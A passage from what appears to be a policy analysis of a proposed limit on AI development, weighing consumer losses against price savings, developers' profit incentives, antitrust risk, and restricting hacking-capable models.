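Customers would still lose something, because better models would arrive later. If the next three models came one, two and three months late, and each was worth an extra $2 a month to a subscriber, the loss in the first year would be about $8 billion. Lower prices would save customers about $15 billion in the same year, leaving them about $7 billion better off. If the delays kept growing, customers could end up worse off in later years, which is one reason to give the limit an end date.

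Each developer's profit from customers now falls by $270 million a month. A developer would accept that only if it thought the reduced danger was worth at least as much to it, or if the research cap saved it as much in research spending. An assessor should check the developers' accounts for these savings. If they exceed the lost profit, the developers would gain from the cap even if AI posed no danger, so their support for it is no longer evidence that they fear anything. Requiring them to spend the savings on safety work would remove that incentive.

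Developers might also leave the spare chips idle to keep the price up, so the rule should require a minimum share of compute for outside customers, as AI Futures Project recommends. Even then, rivals would be agreeing to limit technical development, and such agreements are suspect under both American and European law. The revised rule is much easier to defend than the first one, but it would still be safer as a statute.

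If the danger does come from customers, for example because a model has become skilled at hacking, the developers should limit that use and nothing else. If an outside tester found that a model gives criminals serious help, its developer could withdraw the hacking functions, or the whole model, until it passed the test. The developer would need to apply matching restrictions to its own staff, given where the Hugging Face attack began. Other developers could keep serving as many customers as they liked, at whatever price competition allowed.
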